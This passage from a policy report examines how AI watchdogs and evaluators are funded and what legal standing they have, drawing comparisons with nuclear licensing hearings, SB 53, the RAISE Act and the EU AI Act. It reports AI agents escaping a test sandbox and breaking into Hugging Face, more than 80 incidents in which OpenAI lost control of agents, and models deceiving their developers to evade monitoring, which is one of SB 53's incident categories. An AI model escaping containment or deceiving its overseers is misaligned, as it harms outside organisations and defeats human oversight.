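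California pays much better than Canada, but a group there has to cover its own costs for a year or more and may get nothing back. That arrangement suits an organisation with reserves. Residents who have just heard about a project would probably be better off with the smaller Canadian grant.

### What the AI groups live on

METR is the easiest to examine, because it files a full US tax return. ProPublica's page on METR, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists 2024 revenue of $13,639,155 and expenses of $8,234,524. Contributions made up 99.7% of the revenue, and METR earned nothing from fees. About half of its spending went on salaries.

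METR has unusually varied donors. It lists The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and many others. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never taken money from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them to run their models.

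Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's only full-time employee, wrote on the funding site Manifund in late 2024 that the organization had started that summer with less than $25,000. METR spent about that much on an average day that year. The Midas Project's largest institutional grant by then was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Johnston was trying to raise another $119,000. Its website says that most of its campaign participants are unpaid volunteers.

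The Future of Life Institute is rich by comparison. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. It later moved much of this to related organisations, and a single gift isn't comparable to METR's annual income. But the gift does let the institute pay staff to compile a safety index without relying on a steady flow of new donations.

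SaferAI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small American legal group, are harder to place on the same scale. SaferAI, which relies largely on grants, is French, so US tax filings don't cover it. Small American nonprofits have to disclose much less than METR does. Those with revenue under $50,000 need only send the tax authorities an electronic postcard confirming that they still exist. One online appeal for both The Midas Project and LASST had raised $490 from five supporters.

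### Reading, testing and suing

Reading companies' documents costs little. With its first $25,000 or less and some volunteers, The Midas Project built a site that monitored changes in companies' safety policies, helped lead a petition against OpenAI and ran a campaign against an AI coding company. Johnston thought another $30,000 would be enough to hire a second full-time employee. Johnston admitted that the campaign's results were modest. Johnston had asked the company to test for dangerous capabilities, but it published an acceptable-use policy instead.

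Testing costs more, and the amount depends heavily on the question. By the earlier arithmetic, 300,000 tests could cost $6,000 for short exchanges or $1.5 million for long tasks. Real budgets can be of the same order. The research group Epoch AI tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, and its *Funders* records a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026. That grant alone was twelve times what The Midas Project had in hand or pending in late 2024. It didn't have to cover the people who design the tests and read the results, since Epoch AI has other grants for its general costs.

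Filing a civil case in a US federal court costs about $400, but the lawyers cost far more. A fairly simple case that took 1,000 hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour would cost $400,000 before any expert witness fees, and a case with a lot of discovery could take several times as long. US litigants normally pay their own lawyers even if they win, unless a statute provides otherwise. Watchdogs can avoid much of this expense if they find lawyers who will work for free or employ their own, as Public Citizen does, but most small groups can't count on either option.

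### Philanthropy with ties to the industry

Charitable funding also raises concerns about conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced links between AI companies, their investors, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities support evaluators, and that staff move among all these organizations. He asks how people would react if evaluators of BP and Shell had similar ties to those companies.

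Bak-Coleman takes his standard from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, where the test is whether full disclosure would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". For many people it probably would. But a network of connections can't show that a donor changed a finding, and the donors' interests differ. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic might prefer a gentle report on it, while one who funds evaluators out of fear that AI will cause a catastrophe might prefer an alarming one.

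Some watchdog funding has similar ties to AI developers. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The fund gave The Midas Project its largest early grant, and the group's best-known work criticizes OpenAI, so a suspicious reader could suspect it of favoring Anthropic. However, in March 2025 The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed some earlier voluntary commitments from its website.

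There is better evidence that philanthropy limits which work happens at all. Johnston said some institutional funders had found The Midas Project hard to support because its highly adversarial approach exposed them to legal and reputational risk. METR's work is easier for a foundation to defend, since the companies cooperate with it. This caution will produce more evaluators than watchdogs, even if no donor ever asks a group to soften its criticism.

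METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said in an earlier online post that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers. METR now refuses any gift made by or at the direction of a frontier AI company's employee. On its donation page, The Midas Project states a slightly narrower rule, which excludes direct contributions from the companies it monitors and from their leaders but doesn't mention ordinary staff.

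### Free credits, fees and government money

Without free model credits, METR would need to raise more money or run fewer tests. Adan and colleagues distinguish such credits from philanthropic grants. An evaluator controls a grant for the period it covers, but only partly controls credits, because the company can withdraw them at any time. They cite research suggesting that this kind of dependence can discourage awkward findings even without censorship. A watchdog can avoid the problem by buying its own credits, but only for as long as it can afford them.

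A fee from the developer is a more obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of them. The contract stopped Epoch from saying so until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a new model's impressive score. Readers had been treating the benchmark as independent, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems for it hadn't known who was paying, though none of this shows that the score was wrong.

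Anthropic has been more open about its arrangement with Accenture. In September it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and carry out alignment assessments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, about 24 times what METR spent in 2024.

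The same announcement says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Anthropic will pay for the work directly but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. Anthropic's criticism of the payment model is right, though it is unusual for a company to make such a criticism while announcing the contract.

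In October, Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they are evaluating or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture arguably meets the financial condition. Its annual revenue is around $70 billion, so even all of Anthropic's $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of that. METR would have a far weaker claim to financial independence if it took the same money.

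The larger worry is the rest of the relationship. eWeek's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership* (2025) described a multi-year alliance, with a new Accenture Anthropic Business Group, around the coding product Claude Code. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is now the product's largest deployment. A damning report on Claude could therefore embarrass Accenture in front of its own clients. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, use Enron as their warning about this kind of conflict, because its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees. (Accenture used to be Andersen's consulting sister firm, though the two had separated before Enron collapsed.)

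Government money avoids these commercial ties but brings political ones. An agency can change its priorities after an election, and officials may not want to fund a group that criticises their own policy. US federal grant rules also generally bar recipients from using grant money to lobby or sue the government, which would be less of a problem for an evaluator than for Public Citizen, which does both.

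### The OpenAI subpoenas

A lawsuit between other parties can also cost a watchdog money. In 2025, while fighting Elon Musk's case against it, OpenAI used the discovery process to demand documents from groups that were not parties to the case. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas by October, including The Midas Project, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and LASST.

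Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding groups that had opposed its restructuring, and whether those groups were working with Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side on the restructuring. Some suspicion was reasonable, since Musk had competing business interests and had been a major early donor to the Future of Life Institute.

The demands went well beyond funding. Johnston said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public The Midas Project had spoken to about the restructuring. Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena that also covered messages about SB 53, then still a bill. Both groups denied that Musk funded them. Musk couldn't donate directly to The Midas Project under its current rule anyway, because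 he runs a company it monitors.

None of the recipients seems to have published a full account of its costs. Johnston said the subpoena had made it very hard for The Midas Project to get insurance, which matters a great deal to a group that publishes accusations about large companies. Responding to a subpoena also costs money. Federal rules require whoever issues one to avoid imposing an undue burden, but a recipient who wants to object has at most 14 days and will usually need a lawyer. At an assumed $400 an hour, 40 hours of legal work would cost $16,000, nearly a third of what The Midas Project had in late 2024.

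It is unclear whether OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics, but the effect on funders doesn't depend on the motive. Funders had already told Johnston they worried about legal risk, and the subpoenas were a concrete example of it.

Both sides could have avoided some of this. OpenAI could have asked only about funding from Musk. Watchdogs could publish the names of their larger donors, as Epoch AI does for gifts of $70,000 or more. Some donors might then decide not to give, for fear of being subpoenaed themselves.

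### Who would hand out the money?

Brundage and colleagues say evaluators should disclose their financial relationships, and people who move between companies and auditors should observe cooling-off periods. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Disclosure and cooling-off periods would help readers judge an evaluator but wouldn't fund its work.

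Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund, to which each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put the top companies' capital spending in 2025 at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million that year. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none became too close to one company. Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie at SaferAI, so their own organisations might have benefited.

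Such a fund would fix the most obvious problem with the Accenture deal, because Anthropic would no longer pick the firm it was paying for. But Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should convene the founders and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Companies could also stop contributing if they disliked the results, unless a law required them to pay.

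The eligibility rules matter even more to watchdogs. An assessor would need qualifications such as a record of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and strong internal security. These conditions are sensible for someone who will handle a company's secrets, but they would shut out The Midas Project, which found the missing risk tiers by reading system cards.

| Source of money | Who would allocate it | Could a hostile group qualify? |
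|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | An independent nonprofit advised by industry and civil society | Yes, but only if it could run technical assessments securely |
| Compulsory levy with grants paid in advance | A committee independent of the companies and the regulator, as in Canada | Yes, if it could show that it would add something useful |
| Ordinary government grants | Officials at the agency | Possibly for research, but rarely for campaigns or lawsuits |
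| Reimbursement afterwards | The body that decides the case, as in California | Yes, if it influenced the decision and could afford to wait |

Reimbursement has the test that suits hostile groups best, because a commission can find a group's argument useful without liking the group. But it requires a decision to which the group can contribute, and AI has no equivalent of a utility case. California could try something similar when its attorney general enforces SB 53. In large cases, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays individuals whose information led to a penalty 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and that information can include original analysis of public documents. The same share of a $1 million SB 53 fine would be $100,000 to $300,000. That would be a lot of money for The Midas Project, but the group would receive it only for finding breaches that carry a fine, and only after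 the attorney general had won.

A compulsory levy with some money set aside for uninvited groups looks more promising. The committee awarding the grants would have to include members whom neither the companies nor the large evaluators chose, and it should publish its reasons for refusing an application. It would need to accept that some grants would fund complaints that turned out to be wrong. The sums needn't be large. One per cent of a single $50 million contribution would be $500,000, about four times what Johnston was trying to raise in 2024.

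## Who has the legal right to challenge a developer?

A watchdog that can pay a lawyer still needs legal grounds to sue. Nuclear watchdogs rarely sue plant operators over safety, because the Atomic Energy Act gives them a right to a hearing before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI watchdogs have no equivalent hearing to request. Only public authorities can enforce the new AI safety laws in California and New York, so a group that wants to sue a developer has to find an older law that applies. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) describes how four nonprofits tried this on 12 November 2026. California's attorney general sued OpenAI four days later.

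### The right to a nuclear hearing

Under section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must grant a hearing on a licence to "any person whose interest may be affected" who asks for one, and must admit that person as a party. To decide who qualifies, the NRC borrows the federal courts' test for standing, which requires a petitioner to show an injury that the licence could cause and a favourable ruling could prevent.

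The NRC makes this test easy for people who live near a reactor. When a company applies to build or run one, the NRC presumes that anyone living within 50 miles has standing because a serious accident could affect them, and they don't have to show that an accident is likely. For the proposed Pioneer reactors at Covert, a resident of Kalamazoo, nearly 40 miles away, would qualify. Someone in Chicago, about 75 miles away, would have to explain how the reactors could harm them personally. A group can rely on a member's address if it names the member and the member authorises it to act for them.

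Becoming a party also allows a challenger to seek review in the federal appeals courts. In 2025 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge by Texas and a landowning company to a licence for storing used nuclear fuel, because neither had been a party to the NRC's proceeding. The company had tried to become one, but the NRC refused to admit it.

### What makes a contention admissible

A petitioner with standing also needs at least one contention that meets all of these requirements:

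- It states a specific issue of law or fact and briefly explains the basis for it.
- It falls within the scope of the proceeding and matters to a finding that the NRC has to make.
- It gives the facts or expert opinions that support it and names the documents they come from.
- It identifies the part of the application that is wrong, or something the application should contain and doesn't.

A contention normally can't challenge the NRC's own rules. The NRC tightened these requirements in 1989, after years in which licensing judges had often admitted contentions with little support.

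In 2005, AmerGen applied to run its Oyster Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey for 20 more years, and the judges admitted one objection and rejected another. Water had corroded the steel shell around the reactor where the shell used to rest on sand. A previous owner had removed the sand and coated the steel. Six citizens' groups argued that AmerGen still needed to measure the thickness of the metal regularly with ultrasound, and that its application included no plan to do so. The objection was specific, and it concerned how the plant would manage ageing equipment, which is the subject of a licence renewal. The judges admitted it in February 2006.

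Five weeks later, AmerGen promised to take measurements. The judges declared the contention moot, because AmerGen had supplied what was missing, but let the groups file a new one arguing that the measurements would be too infrequent. AmerGen eventually settled on measuring every four years. The groups wanted more frequent measurements, and they lost at a hearing in 2007, then before the commission, and finally in federal court.

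The rejected contention came from New Jersey's environmental department, which wanted the environmental review to consider an aircraft attack on the plant. The judges ruled that this lay outside a renewal case, and the commission held that environmental law didn't require such an analysis. A federal appeals court agreed in 2009. In 2006, a different appeals court had sided with San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace on a similar question about fuel storage at Diablo Canyon, so whether the law required the analysis depended partly on where the plant was.

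### Asking the NRC to enforce its rules

Anyone can petition the NRC at any time to suspend a licence, order a repair or take other action against a plant. The petitioner doesn't need standing, and no application has to be pending. NRC staff review the petition, usually let the petitioner speak to them, and give written reasons for their decision.

These petitions seldom get the formal result they ask for. The NRC's inspector general found in 2017 that the agency hadn't issued an order in response to any of the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016, though it may have dealt with some of the concerns less formally. The NRC doesn't have to hold a hearing on a petition, and courts rarely review a refusal. Petitioners can at least expect an answer, whereas The Midas Project can't expect one after telling California's attorney general that a developer has broken SB 53.

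### How often intervenors win

Gayed reported the best recent figures, which are NRC forecasts that about nine of 15 cases a year will get past the admission stage and about five will reach an evidentiary hearing. There seems to be no complete public count of who wins after that.

Outright victories are rare:

- In January 1984, licensing judges refused an operating licence for the Byron plant in Illinois because of doubts about the quality of construction work. An appeal board reopened the case, and the plant got its licence later that year.
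- In 1997, judges upheld several objections by Citizens Against Nuclear Trash, a Louisiana group, to a planned uranium enrichment plant. The company abandoned the project in 1998.
- In 2012, Public Citizen and three other groups won their case against a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs. The judges ruled that the applicant couldn't hold a licence because a French utility owned all of it. NRC staff had already reached the same view.

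A count of victories would miss cases like Oyster Creek, where the groups lost but the owner changed its plans after the judges admitted the groups' contention. The groups don't deserve all the credit for that change, since NRC staff had also been asking about the shell.

### Do challenges mainly cause delay?

The nuclear industry has long complained that intervenors cause delay. The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, for example, waited more than six years for its license renewal, while the NRC's target for a contested renewal was 30 months. An intervenor with a weak case has a reason to prolong it, because delay raises the cost of a project even if the intervenor loses.

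The cost of a delay depends a lot on the kind of case. A plant that applies for renewal early enough can keep running after its old licence expires, as Indian Point 2 did for about five years. Delaying a finished new reactor is far more expensive. At the $2.4 million a day that a Diablo Canyon reactor earned around 1990, each month of delay would cost $72 million.

Supporters reply that challenges improve applications and reviews before anyone rules on them. In 1974, an appeal board of the AEC, the NRC's predecessor, wrote that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that the agency's judges later examined. In 1981, the head of the NRC's licensing panel, B. Paul Cotter, argued that staff and companies prepare their work more carefully when they know that someone will question it in public. Cotter was defending his own panel's hearings,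 and care taken in advance is hard to measure. Still, the Oyster Creek case fits his argument quite well. The owner got a better plan for inspecting the shell, and the NRC renewed the licence in April 2009, just before the old one expired.

### Why fear of AI may not count as an injury

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has a concrete, personal injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that a ruling could remedy. A judge may well decide that the risk of AI killing everyone is too speculative to meet this test, despite the enormous harm involved. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers doubted whether anyone could sue to prevent such a disaster.

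The Supreme Court held in 1998 that a concrete injury can give a plaintiff standing even if many people share it. Showing that the injury is imminent is harder. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the court held that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared government surveillance lacked standing. It required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending", and held that plaintiffs can't create standing by spending money to protect themselves from a harm that doesn't meet that test.

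A small risk of harm can sometimes give a group the right to sue if someone can calculate it. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide. Each person's lifetime chance of getting skin cancer because of the rule was about 1 in 200,000, and the group had nearly half a million members, so two or more of them would probably get the disease. There is no comparably accepted estimate of the danger from a particular AI model.

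People near nuclear plants have had an easier route even in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that neighbours of planned reactors in North and South Carolina had standing to sue, largely because of routine effects such as warmer water in the lakes they used. They didn't have to prove that an accident was likely. By the same logic, Hugging Face would find it much easier than a watchdog would to sue over AI agents, because agents have already broken into its systems.

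In 2024 the Supreme Court made it harder for organisations to bring federal cases, ruling that a group can't get standing just by diverting money to oppose something. State courts can set their own standing rules, which helps explain why the nonprofits went to a state court.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and explain any significant changes to it within 30 days. They must also send the state regular summaries, which aren't public, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

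Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers only four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
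3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

By this definition, a model can break into another company without creating a reportable incident. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law because it did not kill or injure anyone and came out of a safety evaluation. The exemption for tests might not cover everything the agents did, because OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the state would still have to show deception that materially increased catastrophic risk.

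Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. Fortune reported that penalties could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state, but they can't force it to investigate.

California's Unfair Competition Law may offer a way around this. It lets plaintiffs sue a business over an "unlawful" practice, and the state's courts have often let them rely on statutes they couldn't enforce directly. A group that lost money or property because a developer breached SB 53 could therefore ask for an injunction under the older law. The developer would argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general. No court seems to have decided the question yet.

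### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The governor negotiated changes that brought it much closer to SB 53 than the version the legislature first passed. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than SB 53's, and it creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Like SB 53, it gives private groups no right to sue.

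The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
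| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |
| What an outside group can do | Report an incident | Send information to the state | Send information, or complain formally if it qualifies |

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that builds an AI system on someone else's general-purpose model (a "downstream provider") has a right to complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the rules. The complaint must give the facts, the provisions concerned and the company's reasons. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the AI Office to a serious risk. Ordinary watchdogs have no specific right to complain about a general-purpose model, but they can still write to the AI Office, and anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the act.

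A watchdog might qualify to complain about a model by releasing a small application built on it. That would look contrived, and the AI Office might not accept it. Consumer organisations that EU countries have approved to represent consumers in court have a stronger option. They can bring a case when a breach of the AI Act harms consumers' collective interests.

Unlike private complainants, the AI Office can demand information from developers. Bot Mutiny cites a Euronews report that the Office has sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act applied, possibly because its main duties concern models on the EU market, and at least some of the models in the Hugging Face attack were experimental.

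### The two November lawsuits

Both November cases are in San Francisco Superior Court and rely on the Unfair Competition Law, but the plaintiffs have very different powers. The nonprofits make their case in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), and the state makes its case in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

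| | Nonprofits against five companies | California against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 12 November 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Plaintiff | Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI | The people of California, through Attorney General Rob Bonta |
| Defendants | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business | The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC |
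| Legal basis | Unfair competition, partly on the ground that the companies are a public nuisance | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| Standing | The groups diverted resources from other work | State law authorises the attorney general to sue without a personal injury |
| Remedy sought | An order to stop developing or deploying new frontier models | Changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties, restitution and surrender of profits |
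| Status | Pending, with no ruling reported | Pending, with no ruling reported |
| Possible discovery | Internal documents and sworn testimony from five companies, if the case survives | The same from OpenAI, in addition to what the state got by subpoena |

### Can nonprofits stop frontier AI?

The nonprofits' complaint starts from the companies' own warnings. For example, it quotes a November filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. It is awkward for the companies to dismiss a danger they have warned about themselves, but those warnings don't make their work illegal.

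According to Bot Mutiny, the groups call five practices unlawful. Two of these are letting AI systems improve themselves and developing artificial general intelligence, and it is hard to name a statute that forbids either. Their objection to systems that hack other people's computers is stronger, since that is normally a crime. But the main computer-crime laws require someone to act knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI can reply that nobody told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

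Private plaintiffs also have to show that they were harmed. Since a 2004 ballot measure, they can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. In *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Swenson (2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the threats from each company's models. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association whose staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. The AI companies will probably argue that dealing with such threats is an AI advocacy group's normal work, so the groups haven't diverted anything.

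The remedy may be the hardest part of the case. California judges can decline an unfair-competition case if it would require them to do a regulator's job or settle complicated economic policy. The ban the groups want on new frontier models at five companies would plausibly require both. The judge would have to decide what counts as a new model, who would check that the companies had stopped, and when they could start again. A narrower order, such as one requiring better isolation during hacking tests, would be easier to defend.

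If the case survives, discovery could be more useful to the groups than the verdict. California lets the parties demand anything relevant to the subject of a case, which here covers most of what five companies know about the dangers of their models. That is far broader than the disclosures an intervenor gets. However, the companies will almost certainly ask the judge to dismiss the case, and may ask to postpone discovery until the judge rules. They will also want a confidentiality order, which could stop the groups' lawyers from publishing documents they obtain.

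The companies can also use discovery to demand records of the work that the groups say they set aside, and may ask about donors. One of the nonprofits' lawyers is from LASST, which received a subpoena from OpenAI in 2025, so the nonprofits have presumably considered this risk.

The case is much broader than anything an intervenor could bring to the NRC. Public Citizen and its partners won at Calvert Cliffs with a narrow argument about who owned the applicant. NRC judges would have refused to hear an argument that nobody should build reactors. Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate lawsuit that pushes in the opposite direction, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

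### California against OpenAI

California's case, which centres on the attack on Hugging Face, is narrower and looks considerably stronger. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

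California Attorney General Bonta's office could demand evidence before it sued. At the end of September, it announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state obtained this count within weeks, whereas METR's investigation of one attack couldn't determine whether OpenAI had disclosed all such incidents.

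The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. This is only the state's account, but if an attorney general can't easily get a full list of incidents, a watchdog that can only ask for one has very little chance. The state can now use discovery in the lawsuit to ask a judge to order OpenAI to answer.

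The possible penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than the maximum fine for a single breach of SB 53. But a court can also count the people a company misled or the misleading statements it made. In 2022, a California appeals court approved penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The state could therefore get far more from OpenAI for misleading the public than for the incidents.

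Watchdogs' allegations don't seem to have shaped the case much. The complaint's introduction doesn't mention The Midas Project or the missing risk tiers, and the legal claims named on its cover don't include SB 53, though the state could still use a breach of SB 53 as an example of an unlawful practice. The state does allege, much as watchdogs have, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, but this allegation concerns the testing of dangerous models. The state relies mainly on the attack, later incidents, and what OpenAI told investigators. It isn't publicly known whether watchdogs' complaints helped persuade Bonta's office to investigate.

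Watchdogs aren't parties to California's lawsuit, so they won't receive OpenAI's documents through discovery. They may be able to read some of them later, because court filings are normally public unless a judge seals them. Watchdogs can also ask to file a brief.

A state lawsuit may affect a developer before a court rules. Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked a judge in September to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told Reuters it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and wouldn't resume until it had more safeguards. The timing doesn't prove that Florida caused the pause, since OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack.

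### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could replace much of this state law. Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with some Democratic support. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Larger developers would face stricter duties, including publishing model cards (similar to system cards), managing catastrophic risks, reporting incidents and undergoing independent audits, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

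OpenAI supports mandatory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Audits that developers can't decline would be a clear improvement on the current practice, in which developers invite evaluators they like. The benefit to watchdogs would depend on who chose the auditors and how much of the auditors' work the public could read.

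The bill's sponsors also want national standards so that rules don't vary by state. This could hurt watchdogs more than the audits help them. If the final text overrode only state laws on frontier AI, it would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but California's lawsuit could probably continue because unfair-competition and nuisance law apply to every business. Broader wording might end that case too. The sponsors describe audits and reports to the government but no new rights for private groups, so watchdogs could lose some state enforcers without gaining the power to enforce the federal rules themselves.

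According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill had not reached the House floor by 17 September. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, someone will have to introduce it again. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so a new version might be quite different.

### Should private groups be able to sue?

The main argument for a private right of action is that a single public enforcer may be too busy, too cautious or too close to the industry. The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, and there is still no public sign of an SB 53 case. The attorney general may have looked at the evidence and disagreed, but outsiders can't tell. With a right to sue, a group could take the question to a judge and would usually get discovery.

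One objection to private lawsuits is that the potential damages can be disproportionate. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without proper consent. In a case about employees' fingerprint scans, the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The state changed the law in 2024 to limit such claims. Competitors could also abuse a right to sue, and a company facing a huge claim may settle a weak case rather than risk losing.

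Letting critics sue under SB 53 would give developers even more reason to write vague rules for themselves. Private enforcement would therefore work much better for duties that the legislature spells out, such as publishing a particular assessment by a particular date.

The nuclear comparison gives only limited support for private lawsuits. Private parties generally can't sue a nuclear plant for breaking the Atomic Energy Act, but they can get a hearing on a licence, petition the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for enforcement, and challenge some of its decisions in court. AI watchdogs have no equivalent rights against a developer. A right to a written answer from the attorney general would be a modest start and would avoid most of the objections to private lawsuits.

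The federal Clean Water Act offers a reasonable model for going further. A private group must give the polluter and the government 60 days' notice before it sues, and it can't sue if the government is already pursuing the same violation in court. Any penalties go to the Treasury, although the polluter may have to pay the group's legal costs if the group wins. An AI version could limit groups to injunctions and legal costs, so that they couldn't profit from suing. It would also have to let groups sue without having lost money or property, because most watchdogs couldn't use it otherwise. Under such a rule, The Midas Project could give OpenAI notice about the missing risk tiers, and OpenAI could avoid a lawsuit by publishing them within 60 days.

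## What happens when models change faster than outsiders can review them?

A 60-day notice period is a modest delay in a pollution case, but at their average pace in autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would release about seven more models in that time. Outside findings therefore often arrive after a release and describe a model the developer has already replaced. How much this matters depends on what the finding is about and whether every release needs a fresh review.

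### The releases of 2026

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (from August) | Framework changes, corrections and addenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 (5th), Sonnet 4.6 (17th) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5th) | | Anthropic's safety framework, version 3.0; Anthropic Risk Report |
| March | | GPT-5.4 (5th) | | |
| April | Mythos Preview (7th, limited), Opus 4.7 (16th) | GPT-5.5 (23rd) | | |
| May | Opus 4.8 (28th) | | | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
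| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9th), Sonnet 5 (30th) | GPT-5.6 preview | | Anthropic's framework at version 3.3 by the 9th; Fable 5 card corrected on the 11th and 25th |
| July | Opus 5 (24th) | GPT-5.6 | | |
| August | | | Gemini 3.7 Flash (13th) | Anthropic Risk Report |
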